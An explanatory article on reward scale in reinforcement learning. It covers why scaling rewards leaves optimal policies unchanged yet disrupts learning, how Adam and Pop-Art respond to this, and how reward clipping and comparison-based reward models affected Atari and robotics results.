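# Reward scale in reinforcement learning: regressing reward values, clipping rewards and learning from comparisons

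## What is reward scale, and why should it matter to a learning system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulation of a robot, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Reward scale is the typical size and spread of these numbers, or of their sums, and it varies widely between tasks. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) contrasts the Atari game Pong, where a point is worth -1 or +1, with Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a single ghost can bring 1,600.

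If every score in Ms. Pac-Man were divided by 1,600, the best way to play would stay the same. Yet a neural network learning from those scores may do well at one scale and fail completely at another. Two common solutions are to clip every reward to a small range and to replace numerical scores with judgements of which behaviour is better. Both lose some of the information about how much better one outcome is than another, and whether that loss is harmless depends on the task.

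### Reward, return and value

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state of the environment, it gives the probability of each action. The return is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ a little below 1:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The scale of returns depends on how often rewards come as well as on how large they are. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a return of 100. The same reward once in a hundred steps gives a return of about 1 on average. Two games with rewards of the same size can therefore differ a hundredfold in the returns that an agent has to predict.

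The value function gives the expected return from a state, or from taking an action in a state, if the agent then follows a given policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures long-run performance. An action that brings no immediate reward can still have a high value if it leads to large rewards later, so a good agent chooses actions by their value. The agent does not know the value function in advance and has to estimate it, now usually with a neural network.

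For many tasks, nobody can write a program that computes the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but they would struggle to express it as a function of the robot's sensors. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to predict reward, and used its predictions to reward the agent in place of the environment. Reward models are now central to training language models from human feedback, where they take a prompt and a response and output a single number (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

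### Two places where a network predicts numbers

Regression means training a network to output a given number, the target. The usual measure of failure is the squared error, the gap between prediction and target multiplied by itself. With f(x) for the network's output on input x, and y for the target, the loss is

½ · (f(x) - y)²

The factor ½ only simplifies the derivative. Training repeatedly changes the network's weights in the direction that lowers this loss. The step size, or learning rate, is a number fixed by the designer that controls how large each change is.

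A reinforcement learning system can use such regression in two places, which are easy to confuse. One is the value function, which takes a state as input and is trained to predict the return. Many algorithms replace the return with an estimate, the next reward plus the discounted value that the network currently predicts for the following state. These targets change during training. As the policy improves, the agent collects more reward, and the network must predict larger numbers than those it learned from at the start.

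The other place is the reward model, which can take a segment, a short clip of the agent's behaviour, and learn to predict its score. The score may come from a person or, in experiments, from a program that has access to the true reward. This is ordinary supervised learning. A clip's score does not change as the policy improves, though later clips may earn higher scores because they show better play. Segments in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds, so a score covered far less behaviour than a typical return.

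A comparison label records which of two segments or responses a judge preferred, or that the judge found them equally good. The label doesn't include a score for either one. The reward model scores both and learns to predict the judge's choice from the difference between the scores.

Reward clipping limits every reward to the range from -1 to +1 before the agent learns from it. A ghost worth 1,600 points then counts as much as one point in Pong.

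Clipping changes the rewards themselves, so it affects every network that learns from them. Learning from comparisons removes regression only from the reward model. The agent still has to fit a value function to sums of that model's outputs, and their scale can still cause trouble there. Christiano and colleagues treated the scale of their reward model as arbitrary, because the model was trained only to compare two sums. They rescaled its outputs to a standard deviation of 0.05 for the Atari games and 1 for the robotics tasks.

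### Why the unit of reward ought not to matter

Multiplying every reward in a task by the same positive number c doesn't change the ranking of policies, including which one is best. Each term of the return is multiplied by c, so every return, and therefore every policy's average return, is too. If policy A collected 12 on average and policy B collected 10, then with c = 1,000 they collect 12,000 and 10,000, so A is still better by the same ratio.

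Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does not change which policies are optimal. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves this in one line, using the linearity of expectation and the fact that a positive multiplier does not change where a function reaches its maximum. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists positive scaling among the changes to a reward function that preserve the set of optimal policies. Such scaling is a change of unit, like measuring a journey in metres instead of kilometres.

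The result holds only if the multiplier is positive and the same for every reward in the task. A negative multiplier would reverse the ranking. Clipping violates the second condition because it divides a reward of 1,600 by 1,600 but leaves a reward of 1 unchanged, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a clipped task has the same best policy as the original.

When one agent trains on several tasks at once, multiplying one task's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy for that task. But if the network is too small to do well on every task, training has to compromise between them, and larger rewards for one task shift the compromise towards that task.

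### Why it matters all the same

The proof concerns which policy is best. It is silent on whether a given procedure will find that policy. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, ran what amounts to a direct test. The task was Catch, a toy game in which the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling ball, and the learner was A2C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together. Luo multiplied all the rewards by a constant, trained the agent, and divided the constant out again before scoring, so that 0 meant random play and 1 perfect play. Twelve runs at each setting gave these results:

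| Rewards multiplied by | Score of A2C in Catch |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 |

The best policy was identical in all three rows, and A2C came close to it in only one.

Reward scale matters because some parts of the learning procedure, most obviously the step size, stay fixed when the rewards grow or shrink. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the network's output is proportional to f(x) - y, the output minus the target. If the network outputs 0, a target of 1,600 therefore produces a correction 1,600 times as large as a target of 1 does at the same step size. van Hasselt and colleagues observed that it is hard to choose a suitable step size without knowing the magnitude of the loss, and that large updates can move the weights of a deep network into regions where its error is high.

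Reward scale also matters because designers usually initialise a network so that its first outputs are small. These outputs are roughly the right size if the returns in a task are around 1. If returns run into the thousands, the outputs must change a great deal before they are useful as predictions, and learning is slow because the step size has to be small enough to keep training stable despite the large errors.

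When several tasks share one network, errors on each task change the same weights. *ARROW* (2026), a study of agents that learn a series of tasks, reports that when one policy network served Atari games whose reward magnitudes spanned a factor of a thousand, the games with the highest returns dominated the updates. Learning on the low-magnitude games suffered until the researchers gave each game its own multiplier. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in a shared value function trained with squared error. It also notes that newer algorithms are less sensitive to reward scale because they normalise rewards or have the value network predict a distribution over categories instead of a single number.

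The entropy bonus is a different matter, because here scale changes the goal as well as the search for it. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Many algorithms add a bonus for it, so that the agent keeps exploring and does not settle on the first behaviour that works. In the version set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent maximises the discounted sum of r + α·H, where H is the entropy and α a positive weight known as the temperature. Now multiply the rewards by c and leave α alone:

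c·r + α·H = c · (r + (α/c)·H)

By the argument about units, the c outside the bracket doesn't change which policy is best, but the c inside can. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 has the same effect as dividing the entropy weight by 1,000, which makes the bonus almost negligible. Dividing the rewards by 1,000 makes the bonus a thousand times as important, and the best policy moves towards choosing at random. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They identified exactly which changes to a reward function leave the best entropy-regularised policy unchanged for a fixed entropy weight, and positive scaling is not among them.

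*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used algorithm of this kind, called the method "particularly sensitive" to reward scale. With small rewards, its policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit the reward signal. This is less of a problem now because most later algorithms in the same family adjust the temperature automatically during training, which *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) counts as a key advance.

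The damage done by a change of reward scale is hard to predict. In a miniature version of Breakout, Luo found that A2C kept 77 per cent of its scoring rate when rewards were a hundredth of their normal size, and 92 per cent when they were a hundred times as large. In a miniature Freeway, it lost more than 99 per cent of its scoring rate when rewards were a tenth of their normal size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had already reported that rescaling rewards could have a large effect on DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, but that the results were inconsistent across environments and scaling values.

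For a single task with a steady reward scale, the scale is a tuning problem. Whoever trains the agent can adjust the learning rate and entropy bonus to suit the rewards. Christiano and colleagues noted that, for their Atari reward model, changing the learning rates and entropy bonus would have been equivalent to normalising the outputs.

Tuning is not enough when one setting has to work for many reward scales. In 2015, DeepMind researchers trained their DQN agent on a varied set of Atari games using the same settings for every game, and they clipped the rewards to make that possible. Scale can also vary within a single task, and no single multiplier chosen at the start can correct for that. A task may have both small, frequent rewards and large, rare ones, or its rewards may grow during training as the agent improves.

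In simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model that learned to predict comparisons "worked much better" than one that learned to predict numerical scores. They thought this was probably because the scale of rewards varies substantially, which complicates the regression, whereas predicting comparisons smooths the problem. In the Atari games, they had clipped the rewards, so the model effectively predicted only their sign and differences in scale did not matter. Neither kind of label was consistently better there. These results fit their explanation, but they did not test it by changing only the reward scale.

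## Why does regression become hard when reward magnitudes vary?

Larger targets produce larger corrections. In the simplest kind of model, these are exactly the corrections needed to fit the larger targets, so they don't by themselves explain why regression becomes hard.

Take a linear model with a single weight, f(x) = w·x, and train it on one input x with target y. Gradient descent subtracts the step size α times the derivative of the loss from each weight. The derivative of ½·(w·x - y)² with respect to w is (w·x - y)·x, so one step changes the error as follows:

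new error = (1 - α·x²) · old error

When a linear model with one weight is trained by gradient descent on half the squared error, each step multiplies the error by (1 − αx²), where x is the input and α is the learning rate. This factor does not depend on the target. With x = 1 and α = 0.1, the error shrinks by a tenth at every step, so a model that starts at 0 comes within 1 per cent of its target in 44 steps, whether that target is 1 or 1,600. The same is true of linear models with many weights and many examples, because the curvature of the loss (the rate at which its slope changes) depends only on the inputs. Changing the unit of reward therefore does not change the relative speed of learning for a linear model with one task, and the difficulty has other sources.

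### Two weights multiplied together

A deep network passes its input through several layers, and the weights of one layer multiply the outputs of the layer before. The smallest model with this property has two weights and an input fixed at 1, so that f = w·v. Fit it to a target c:

loss = ½ · (w·v - c)²

derivative with respect to w = (w·v - c) · v

derivative with respect to v = (w·v - c) · w

The correction to each weight is now the error times the other weight. If c is large, at least one weight must also become large, which makes the loss more sensitive to changes in the other.

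Any pair of weights with w·v = c is a solution. At such a pair, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction is w² + v². This is smallest at the balanced solution, where both weights equal √c and the curvature is 2c. Near a solution with curvature k, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by about 1 - α·k, which is the linear formula with k in place of x². The error shrinks only if the step size α is below 2/k, which is 1/c at the balanced solution. Unbalanced solutions have higher curvature and need even smaller steps.

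Suppose that one step size has to serve several targets, and that the largest is 1,000. It can then be no more than 0.001. The last column of this table gives the number of steps near the balanced solution that cut the error a hundredfold at that step size:

| Target c | Curvature | Step size must stay below | Steps needed at a step size of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | about 2,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.1 | about 230 |
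| 100 | 200 | 0.01 | about 21 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.001 | at the limit of stability |

If the only target were 1, a step size of 0.5 would remove almost all of the error in one step once the weights were close. With a target of 1,000, the same step size would multiply a small error by 999 and reverse its sign.

Adding layers widens the range. With three weights multiplied together, the curvature at the balanced solution is 3·c^(4/3), which is 3 for a target of 1 and 30,000 for a target of 1,000. As the number of layers grows, the exponent of c approaches 2.

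### Updates to the lower layers

van Hasselt and colleagues reached the exponent of 2 by a different argument, which applies to networks of ordinary size. They wrote the network as f(x) = W·h(x) + b, where h(x) stands for everything the lower layers compute and W for the weights of the top layer. The update to W is proportional to the error. They considered this appropriate, because the weights W themselves have to grow in proportion to the targets. The update to the lower layers is proportional to the error multiplied by W. Both factors grow with the targets, so the update grows with their square. Doubling the targets quadruples the changes to the lower layers, "for no clear reason", since the top layer alone could have supplied the extra scale.

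In the two-weight model, the quadratic argument corresponds to the solution w = c, v = 1, where the top weight carries all of the scale. The curvature there is c² + 1, so with c = 1,000 the step size has to stay below about two millionths. At the balanced solution, the two weights share the scale equally and the curvature grows only in proportion to c. The quadratic argument also assumes that the top layer has already grown to fit the scale of its targets. But at the start of training, W is small whatever the task, and only the error reflects the size of the rewards.

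Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that in many algorithms the size of the updates grows linearly with the returns. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Inflation*, derived a linear rule for the policy's gradient but a quadratic one for the value function's. Where reward scale enters each update may partly explain the difference. The policy's update multiplies a difference between returns, which grows with reward scale, by a term that does not. The value function's update multiplies the prediction error by the network's sensitivity to its weights, and both can grow with reward scale. The quadratic rule is best read as an approximation, because Lee and colleagues assumed that this sensitivity grows as fast as the network's outputs. At the balanced solution of the two-weight model, it grows more slowly, as the square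 root of c.

### What Adam changes

Few people now train deep networks with plain gradient descent. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (s). Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, it changes the weight by

α · m / (√s + ε)

where ε is a very small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes c times as large, m grows by a factor of c and √s does too, and the two cancel. The change to each weight is then roughly α at most, whatever the size of the rewards. RMSprop, an earlier optimiser, also divides by a running average of recent gradient sizes.

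The cancellation removes the explosion in the two-weight example, but it makes training time depend on the scale of the targets. If a weight moves by about 0.001 per step, it needs about a thousand steps to go from 0 to 1 and about a million to go from 0 to 1,000. In the linear model, plain gradient descent took equally long for both. In a deep network, each weight has less far to move because several layers can share the growth, but distant targets still take longer.

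In the Atari game Skiing, the agent receives a large negative reward at every step, so the correct values are far from the near-zero outputs of a new network. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, trained an agent on this game with Adam and found that its average value estimate could take 500 million frames to become accurate. Starting the output layer's constant term at a suitable value removed this delay, and the agent passed human level in under two billion frames.

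When gradients are so small that √s is less than the constant ε, ε dominates the denominator and the updates shrink along with the rewards. Schaul and colleagues plotted the size of Adam's updates against the size of the loss in 12 Atari games, with ε = 0.001. Losses above about 1 led to updates of roughly the same size, but smaller losses led to smaller updates. Kingma and Ba's default ε is 10⁻⁸, so with that setting the problem appears only at much smaller gradients.

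How much Adam helps depends on whether reward sizes vary between tasks with separate networks, between tasks that share a network, between moments within one task, or between early and late training.

### Separate networks, one set of hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that a designer fixes before training, such as the step size. When each task has its own network but the networks all use the same hyperparameters, a step size small enough for the task with the largest returns is too small for the other tasks, as in the table above.

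van Hasselt and colleagues measured how wide the range is in practice. They trained Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, separately on 57 Atari games and recorded the norm of the gradient, a single number for its overall size. For each game they took the median over training. With the original rewards, the medians for 95 per cent of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, a factor of over a million. With DQN's usual clipping, which limits the prediction errors as well as the rewards, they still spanned almost four. Clipped rewards can be frequent in one game and rare in another, so a substantial spread is not surprising. When the researchers left the rewards unclipped and continually rescaled the targets with a method called Pop-Art, the range fell below two orders of magnitude, roughly from 1 to 20.

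They concluded that no step size could suit all the games without clipping or rescaling, because the updates would be far too small on some or far too large on others. Adam should help most here, since each game's network has its own running averages. Evidence from Schaul and colleagues supports this. Loss sizes in their Atari experiments varied by up to ten orders of magnitude between games, yet rescaling the errors made no meaningful difference to aggregate performance for an agent that learned one value function per game. They thought Adam was the main reason. A similar agent trained with simpler optimisers, such as plain gradient descent, played at about the level of chance, even after they searched over learning rates. They ran one training run per game, and their agent was already well tuned for Atari, so the result does not show that Adam alone would be enough for an untuned agent.

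In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested PPO, a popular algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together, on 57 Atari games. The highest possible scores in these games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. With one set of hyperparameters, PPO did much worse without reward clipping than with it. By far the most effective modification they tried was compressing the value function's targets with a logarithm. Because this leaves the rewards unchanged, the result suggests that regression in the value function caused much of the drop in performance.

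Regression is not always the cause of the difficulty. In a small test by Hessel and colleagues, an agent moved along a chain of nine states, and its performance fell quickly when they multiplied the rewards by a factor well above or below 1. The agent stored its values in a table, which is a linear model, so for a given policy its value estimates should have converged at the same relative speed at every scale. The policy update is a more likely cause, because it grows with the returns even though the policy the agent has to reach stays the same. Hessel and colleagues noted that retuning the learning rate for each scale would have solved this tiny problem but would not suffice for larger ones. In their view, Adam and RMSprop provide "some degree of invariance", but less than normalising the targets does.

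### One network shared by several tasks

When tasks share weights, the optimiser receives only the sum of their gradients. Suppose that for some weight the gradient from one task is 1,000 and the gradient from another is -1. The sum is 999, so the weight moves almost exactly as it would without the second task. Adam divides this sum by its typical size, which makes the step smaller but doesn't change its direction, so the second task still has only a thousandth of the influence of the first.

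The imbalance between tasks can be larger than the difference in their rewards. If one task's returns are a hundred times as large as another's, its squared errors are typically ten thousand times as large when both predictions have the same relative error. The same quadratic scaling can make its gradients in the shared lower layers nearly ten thousand times as large.

In a second experiment that isolates this effect well, Schaul and colleagues gave the network ten output layers, or heads, on top of shared lower layers. Each head predicted the return for a different combination of discount factor (five values from 0 to 1) and reward type (clipped or unclipped). All ten learned from the same game at the same time, and for each episode the agent chose the head most likely to earn a high score. Without rescaling, losses typically differed about a hundredfold between discount factors, and by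 more between clipped and unclipped rewards.

Both versions used Adam. Rescaling the errors made no meaningful difference with one head, but with ten it brought a large improvement and made every head's predictions more accurate. Without rescaling, the ten-head agent did little better than the one-head agent. So Adam compensates for differences of scale between separate networks, but not within a shared one. The same problem occurred in *ARROW*, where games with high returns dominated a shared policy network.

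Reward magnitudes can also vary within a single task. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) concerns models that should answer a question only when their chance of being right exceeds a target probability p, and otherwise abstain. One policy serves all values of p, so the large penalties for wrong answers at high p can dominate the gradient and weaken learning at lower p. They also make the size of the gradient jump sharply from batch to batch. The proposed remedy is to multiply the rewards by a positive factor that falls as p rises. Like the changes of unit discussed earlier, this leaves the theoretical choice between answering and abstaining the same at every p. The problem here arises in policy updates and does not involve regression on values.

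### Rare large rewards within one task

The Atari game Asterix has an extreme example of a rare, large reward. Its score counter has six digits and returns to zero at a million, so the agent receives a reward of -1,000,000 in one step.

To study such events outside any game, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to output the value of a 16-digit binary number. The network had three hidden layers of ten units each. Most inputs were random numbers from 0 to 1,023, but every 1,000 samples the input was sixteen ones, whose value is 65,535.

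The value of a binary number is a weighted sum of its digits, so a linear model could represent this function exactly. But the targets are so imbalanced that if the network outputs 0 for every input, the one large target contributes about twelve times as much squared error as the other 999 samples together.

The researchers measured the error on each new sample before training on it, over 5,000 samples and 50 repetitions, and searched over step sizes from 0.00001 to 1. The best step size for plain gradient descent was about 0.0003. Larger steps disrupted the network too much when 65,535 appeared, but this one was so small that the network learned slowly from the ordinary numbers, and its error was almost flat between the spikes. With adaptive normalisation of the targets, the best step size was ten times as large. Without a correction, however, changing the scale after a spike also changed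 the network's outputs for small numbers. Pop-Art makes this correction, and it performed much better than either alternative.

They also tried RMSprop and left it out of their graph because its results were "very similar" to those of plain gradient descent. A calculation with Adam's default settings shows why dividing by recent gradient sizes does not solve the problem. Suppose that the gradient for some weight has been 1 for a long time, and that a single gradient of 1,000 then arrives. The average m gives a new gradient a weight of 0.1, so it rises to about 101. The average s gives a new squared gradient a weight of 0.001, so it rises to about 1,001, and its square root to about 32. The weight moves by about 3.2 times α, whereas plain gradient descent would have moved it by 1,000 times α. Adam has absorbed most of the blow. (Kingma and Ba's formula for the largest step, when a gradient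 arrives after nothing but zeros, gives the same figure of 3.2.)

After the spike, the average s decays slowly, so Adam keeps dividing ordinary gradients by an inflated √s. Once the spike has faded from m, a gradient of 1 moves the weight only about a thirtieth as far as it did before. A thousand steps later, √s is still about 19. If another large reward arrives then, learning from the small rewards never returns to its normal speed. Adam therefore protects the weights from a sudden large update but slows learning between the large rewards, much as the smaller step size did in the binary experiment.

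### Rewards that grow as the agent improves

A step size tuned early in training can become too large as the agent's returns grow. In the two-weight model, a step size of 0.05 is well below the stability limit when the target is around 1, but training becomes unstable once the target exceeds 20.

Adam can adjust to a gradual change in the size of gradients, because its averages cover roughly the last thousand steps. But it does not make the weights move further per step as the targets move further from the network's predictions. Large targets can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, and Adam cannot be expected to repair that damage.

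In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed that training on targets with a large average can impair a network's later learning, even without reinforcement learning. They trained networks to output random numbers for images of handwritten digits, adding the same constant to every target. Then they gave the networks new random targets, either with the same constant or with none. The larger the constant in the first stage, the worse the networks learned in the second. The targets stayed fixed throughout the first stage, so the cause was the size of their average rather than a change in the targets. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

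A network could in principle absorb an added constant in its output bias, which is a single number. Lyle and colleagues found signs that networks instead encode the constant along one direction in the features computed by the lower layers, and that this direction becomes much larger than the others. The loss is then very steep in one direction and shallow in the others, as in the two-weight table. Adam rescales each weight separately, so it generally can't correct a direction that involves many weights. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a second possible mechanism, in which poorly predicted large targets produce large gradients that may make the weights themselves grow rapidly.

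Large values can cause this damage even when the rewards are small. In another test by Lyle and colleagues, an agent earned a reward of 1 for naming an image's category. Because the discount factor was 0.99, the correct values were still near 100. The network had to learn differences of about 1 between actions whose values were all near 100, and it lost some of its ability to learn even with layer normalisation.

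*Stop Regressing* (2024) reports a similar test in which the targets changed over time. A network learned to predict a number from a small photograph. Each target was a value between -1 and 1 plus a constant, which the researchers increased. With squared error, the network lost its ability to fit the new targets quickly. Networks that predicted a distribution over categories instead of a single number lost less of this ability, and tended to reach the same error whatever the constant. This is some evidence that the squared-error loss is part of the problem, although the task was artificial.

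Slow growth in rewards can improve learning. Lee and colleagues multiplied rewards by a factor that rose gradually during training, and scored the agents on the original rewards. On eight simulated control tasks, with ten runs per setting, growth of 2 per cent every 100,000 steps raised the average normalised score from 68.6 to 81.3, while growth of 10 per cent lowered it to 46.6. Over the three million steps of training, these rates compound to multiply the rewards by about 1.8 and 17. Larger gradients alone may explain little of the gain at 2 per cent, because increasing the learning rates by 2 per cent instead lowered the score to 59.2. Lee and colleagues stored old rewards at their old scale, so the agent gave more weight to recent experience, which they think partly explains the gain. Their schedule was also smooth and the same for every reward, whereas an agent's returns in a game can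 jump within a few episodes when it discovers a new source of points.

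## Why did clipping rewards work in Atari, and where does it fail?

DeepMind's researchers clipped rewards from the first version of the deep Q-network (DQN). In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the agent on seven games. Its network took the last four screen frames as input and estimated, for each available action, the return that would follow from choosing it. The reward was the change in the game's score, so without clipping, the size of the network's regression targets would have depended on how many points each game awarded.

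During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with -1, and left rewards of 0 unchanged. They did this to limit the size of the error derivatives, which makes it easier to use the same learning rate in several games. They also noted that the agent might play worse because it cannot tell rewards of different sizes apart.

Mnih and colleagues tested the agents on the games' unclipped scores. DQN beat a human expert's typical score in Breakout (168 against 31), Enduro (470 against 368) and Pong (20 against -3). It was far behind the expert in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which they attributed to the need for long-term strategies. They reported no runs without clipping, so their results do not show how much it helped or hurt in any of the seven games.

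*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the work to 49 games. The researchers trained a separate network for each game with the same architecture and settings. They again clipped rewards only during training, and for the same reason: the scale of scores varies greatly from game to game. A3C, a 2016 algorithm that trains a policy alongside a value function, also learned from clipped rewards, according to *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

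DQN also clipped the prediction errors. Error clipping limits how far one surprising reward can move the weights but does not shrink the reward in the target, whereas reward clipping changes what the agent is trained to maximize.

### Clipping and taking the sign

The rule of 2013 takes the sign of each reward, whereas the wording of 2015 describes a cut at -1 and +1. The two rules differ for rewards between those limits:

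| Original reward | Sign | Clipped to the range -1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| -500 | -1 | -1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1 |

Atari scores are whole numbers, so every non-zero reward is at least 1 in size, and clipping rewards to the range −1 to 1 gives the same result as keeping only their sign. In a task with fractional rewards, clipping keeps the differences among rewards smaller than 1 in size and removes only the differences in size above 1.

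The effect of clipping therefore depends on the unit of reward. If a designer first divided all the rewards in a game by the size of the largest one, clipping would change nothing. But the designer would have to know the largest reward in advance, and the small rewards could become tiny. Van Hasselt and colleagues made a related objection to the fixed range. It simplifies the rewards because most Atari rewards lie outside it, and a learning algorithm meant to be general should not need that knowledge about Atari.

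### How often, not how much

Suppose that a game never gives negative rewards. After the sign rule, the reward at each step is 1 if the agent scored and 0 if it did not. The clipped return is then

G = s₀ + γ·s₁ + γ²·s₂ + …

where each s is 1 or 0. This is a count of the steps on which the agent scored, with later ones discounted. If the game also has penalties, the clipped return is the discounted number of gains minus the discounted number of losses.

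Clipping can go wrong in an invented game where the player repeatedly chooses between eating three pellets worth 10 points each and catching one ghost worth 200. Both options take the same time.

| Choice | Points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three pellets | 30 | 3 |
| One ghost | 200 | 1 |

The agent trained on clipped rewards chooses the pellets. After ten such choices it has 300 points, while a player who chose the ghosts has 2,000. Longer training would not help, because the agent is already maximising the rewards it receives, and a better learner would choose the pellets even more reliably. Raising the value of the ghost to a million points would not help either, because that reward would still be clipped to 1.

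Discounting doesn't correct the clipped agent's preference for the pellets. If the pellets arrive after 10, 20 and 30 steps and the ghost after 30, with γ = 0.99, the clipped returns are about 2.46 for the pellets and 0.74 for the ghost. With the original points, the returns are about 25 and 148.

Leaving discounting aside, a policy's true return is the number of times it scores multiplied by the average size of a score. Clipping drops the average size, so the clipped agent goes wrong only when a policy that scores less often has a higher total because its scores are larger. In the example, if a ghost were worth 20 points, the pellets would be the right choice with or without clipping.

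### Why counting suits many Atari games

In Pong, where every point is worth 1, clipping changes nothing. In many other games it changes the rewards but still encourages useful behavior. Schaul and colleagues observed that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games. A player who hits more targets, or survives longer to hit more, usually increases both the number of rewards and the total score.

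Clipping can also make a game easier to learn. If a game gives 99 rewards of 10 points and one of 10,000, the large reward makes up 91 per cent of the total, so an agent learning from the original scores depends heavily on one rare event. After clipping, the large reward makes up 1 per cent of the total, and each of the other 99 is just as informative. Sullivan and colleagues described this as an increase in the effective density of rewards.

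Clipping may help most when large rewards come late and the agent has to master a less rewarding stage first. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, call such tasks progressive. They were concerned that errors on the large, late rewards dominate training and worsen the agent's play in the early stage, so that it can no longer reach the later one. They noted that agents trained with clipped rewards are less prone to this, because all rewards above the limit count the same.

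Exponential Pong, a version of Pong built to demonstrate the problem, multiplies every reward by 2ⁿ, where n is the player's current score. By the last point of a perfect game, the multiplier is about a million. Two agents that learned from the unclipped rewards, one using Pop-Art and the other compressing its targets with a function close to a square root, essentially failed. Clipping each reward to its sign turns the game back into ordinary Pong, which DQN had learned to play well in 2013. Winning every point is optimal with or without clipping, so clipping would remove the difficulty here without changing what counts as perfect play.

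### Returns still differ after clipping

Clipping limits the size of returns to at most 100 when γ = 0.99, but it doesn't prevent them from being very small. If the only reward is a 1 received 500 steps later, the return is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, roughly 15,000 times smaller than the maximum.

Sullivan and colleagues pointed out that some Atari games guarantee a reward at every step, while in others the agent has to learn complex behaviour before it sees any positive reward. This difference helps explain why the typical gradients of agents trained with clipped rewards still spanned almost four orders of magnitude in measurements by van Hasselt and colleagues.

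*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) describes a method that corrects for this remaining difference. The agent's training includes a bonus whose size depends on the average absolute reward in the current batch of experience. When rewards are -1, 0 or +1, that average is the fraction of steps with a non-zero reward. The bonus therefore stays small in games where rewards are rare, so it doesn't outweigh them.

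### What happened in 57 games without clipping

van Hasselt and colleagues made the most detailed game-by-game comparison. They compared Double DQN with clipped rewards to Double DQN with unclipped rewards and Pop-Art. The clipped agent's scores came from earlier work. The comparison therefore sets clipping against another remedy for reward scale, and does not show what happens when there is no remedy at all.

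The unclipped agent trained for 200 million frames per game, and its best version was scored over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. To make games comparable, scores were converted to a scale where random play is 0 per cent and a human tester is 100 per cent. The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where both scored nothing. The median difference was 0.4 per cent in favour of the unclipped agent, and the mean difference was 34 per cent.

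The median is safer to rely on than the mean, because applying the published formula to the published scores does not reproduce the mean. The mismatch comes from Video Pinball, where the human tester scored only 1,411 points more than random play. Dividing by that small difference turns the clipped agent's lead of about 254,000 points into nearly 18,000 percentage points. This game alone would lower the mean over 57 games by about 315 percentage points, and gains in other games are too small to make up for it. The published mean may use a different normalisation.

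Neither average conveys how much the results changed from game to game:

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Unclipped, with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 160.7 | 68.1 | 102.1 |
| Pong | -20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
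| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, as in the pellet example, an agent trained with clipped rewards got no more for eating a ghost than for eating a pellet. An agent trained without clipping learned to hunt ghosts and scored 83 per cent more points than the first. In Pong, where clipping has no effect on the rewards, the two agents scored almost the same.

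In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent learned to quickly shoot a mothership, the most valuable target, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved instead of targeting the mothership. This safer and more uniform strategy earned more points over a whole game.

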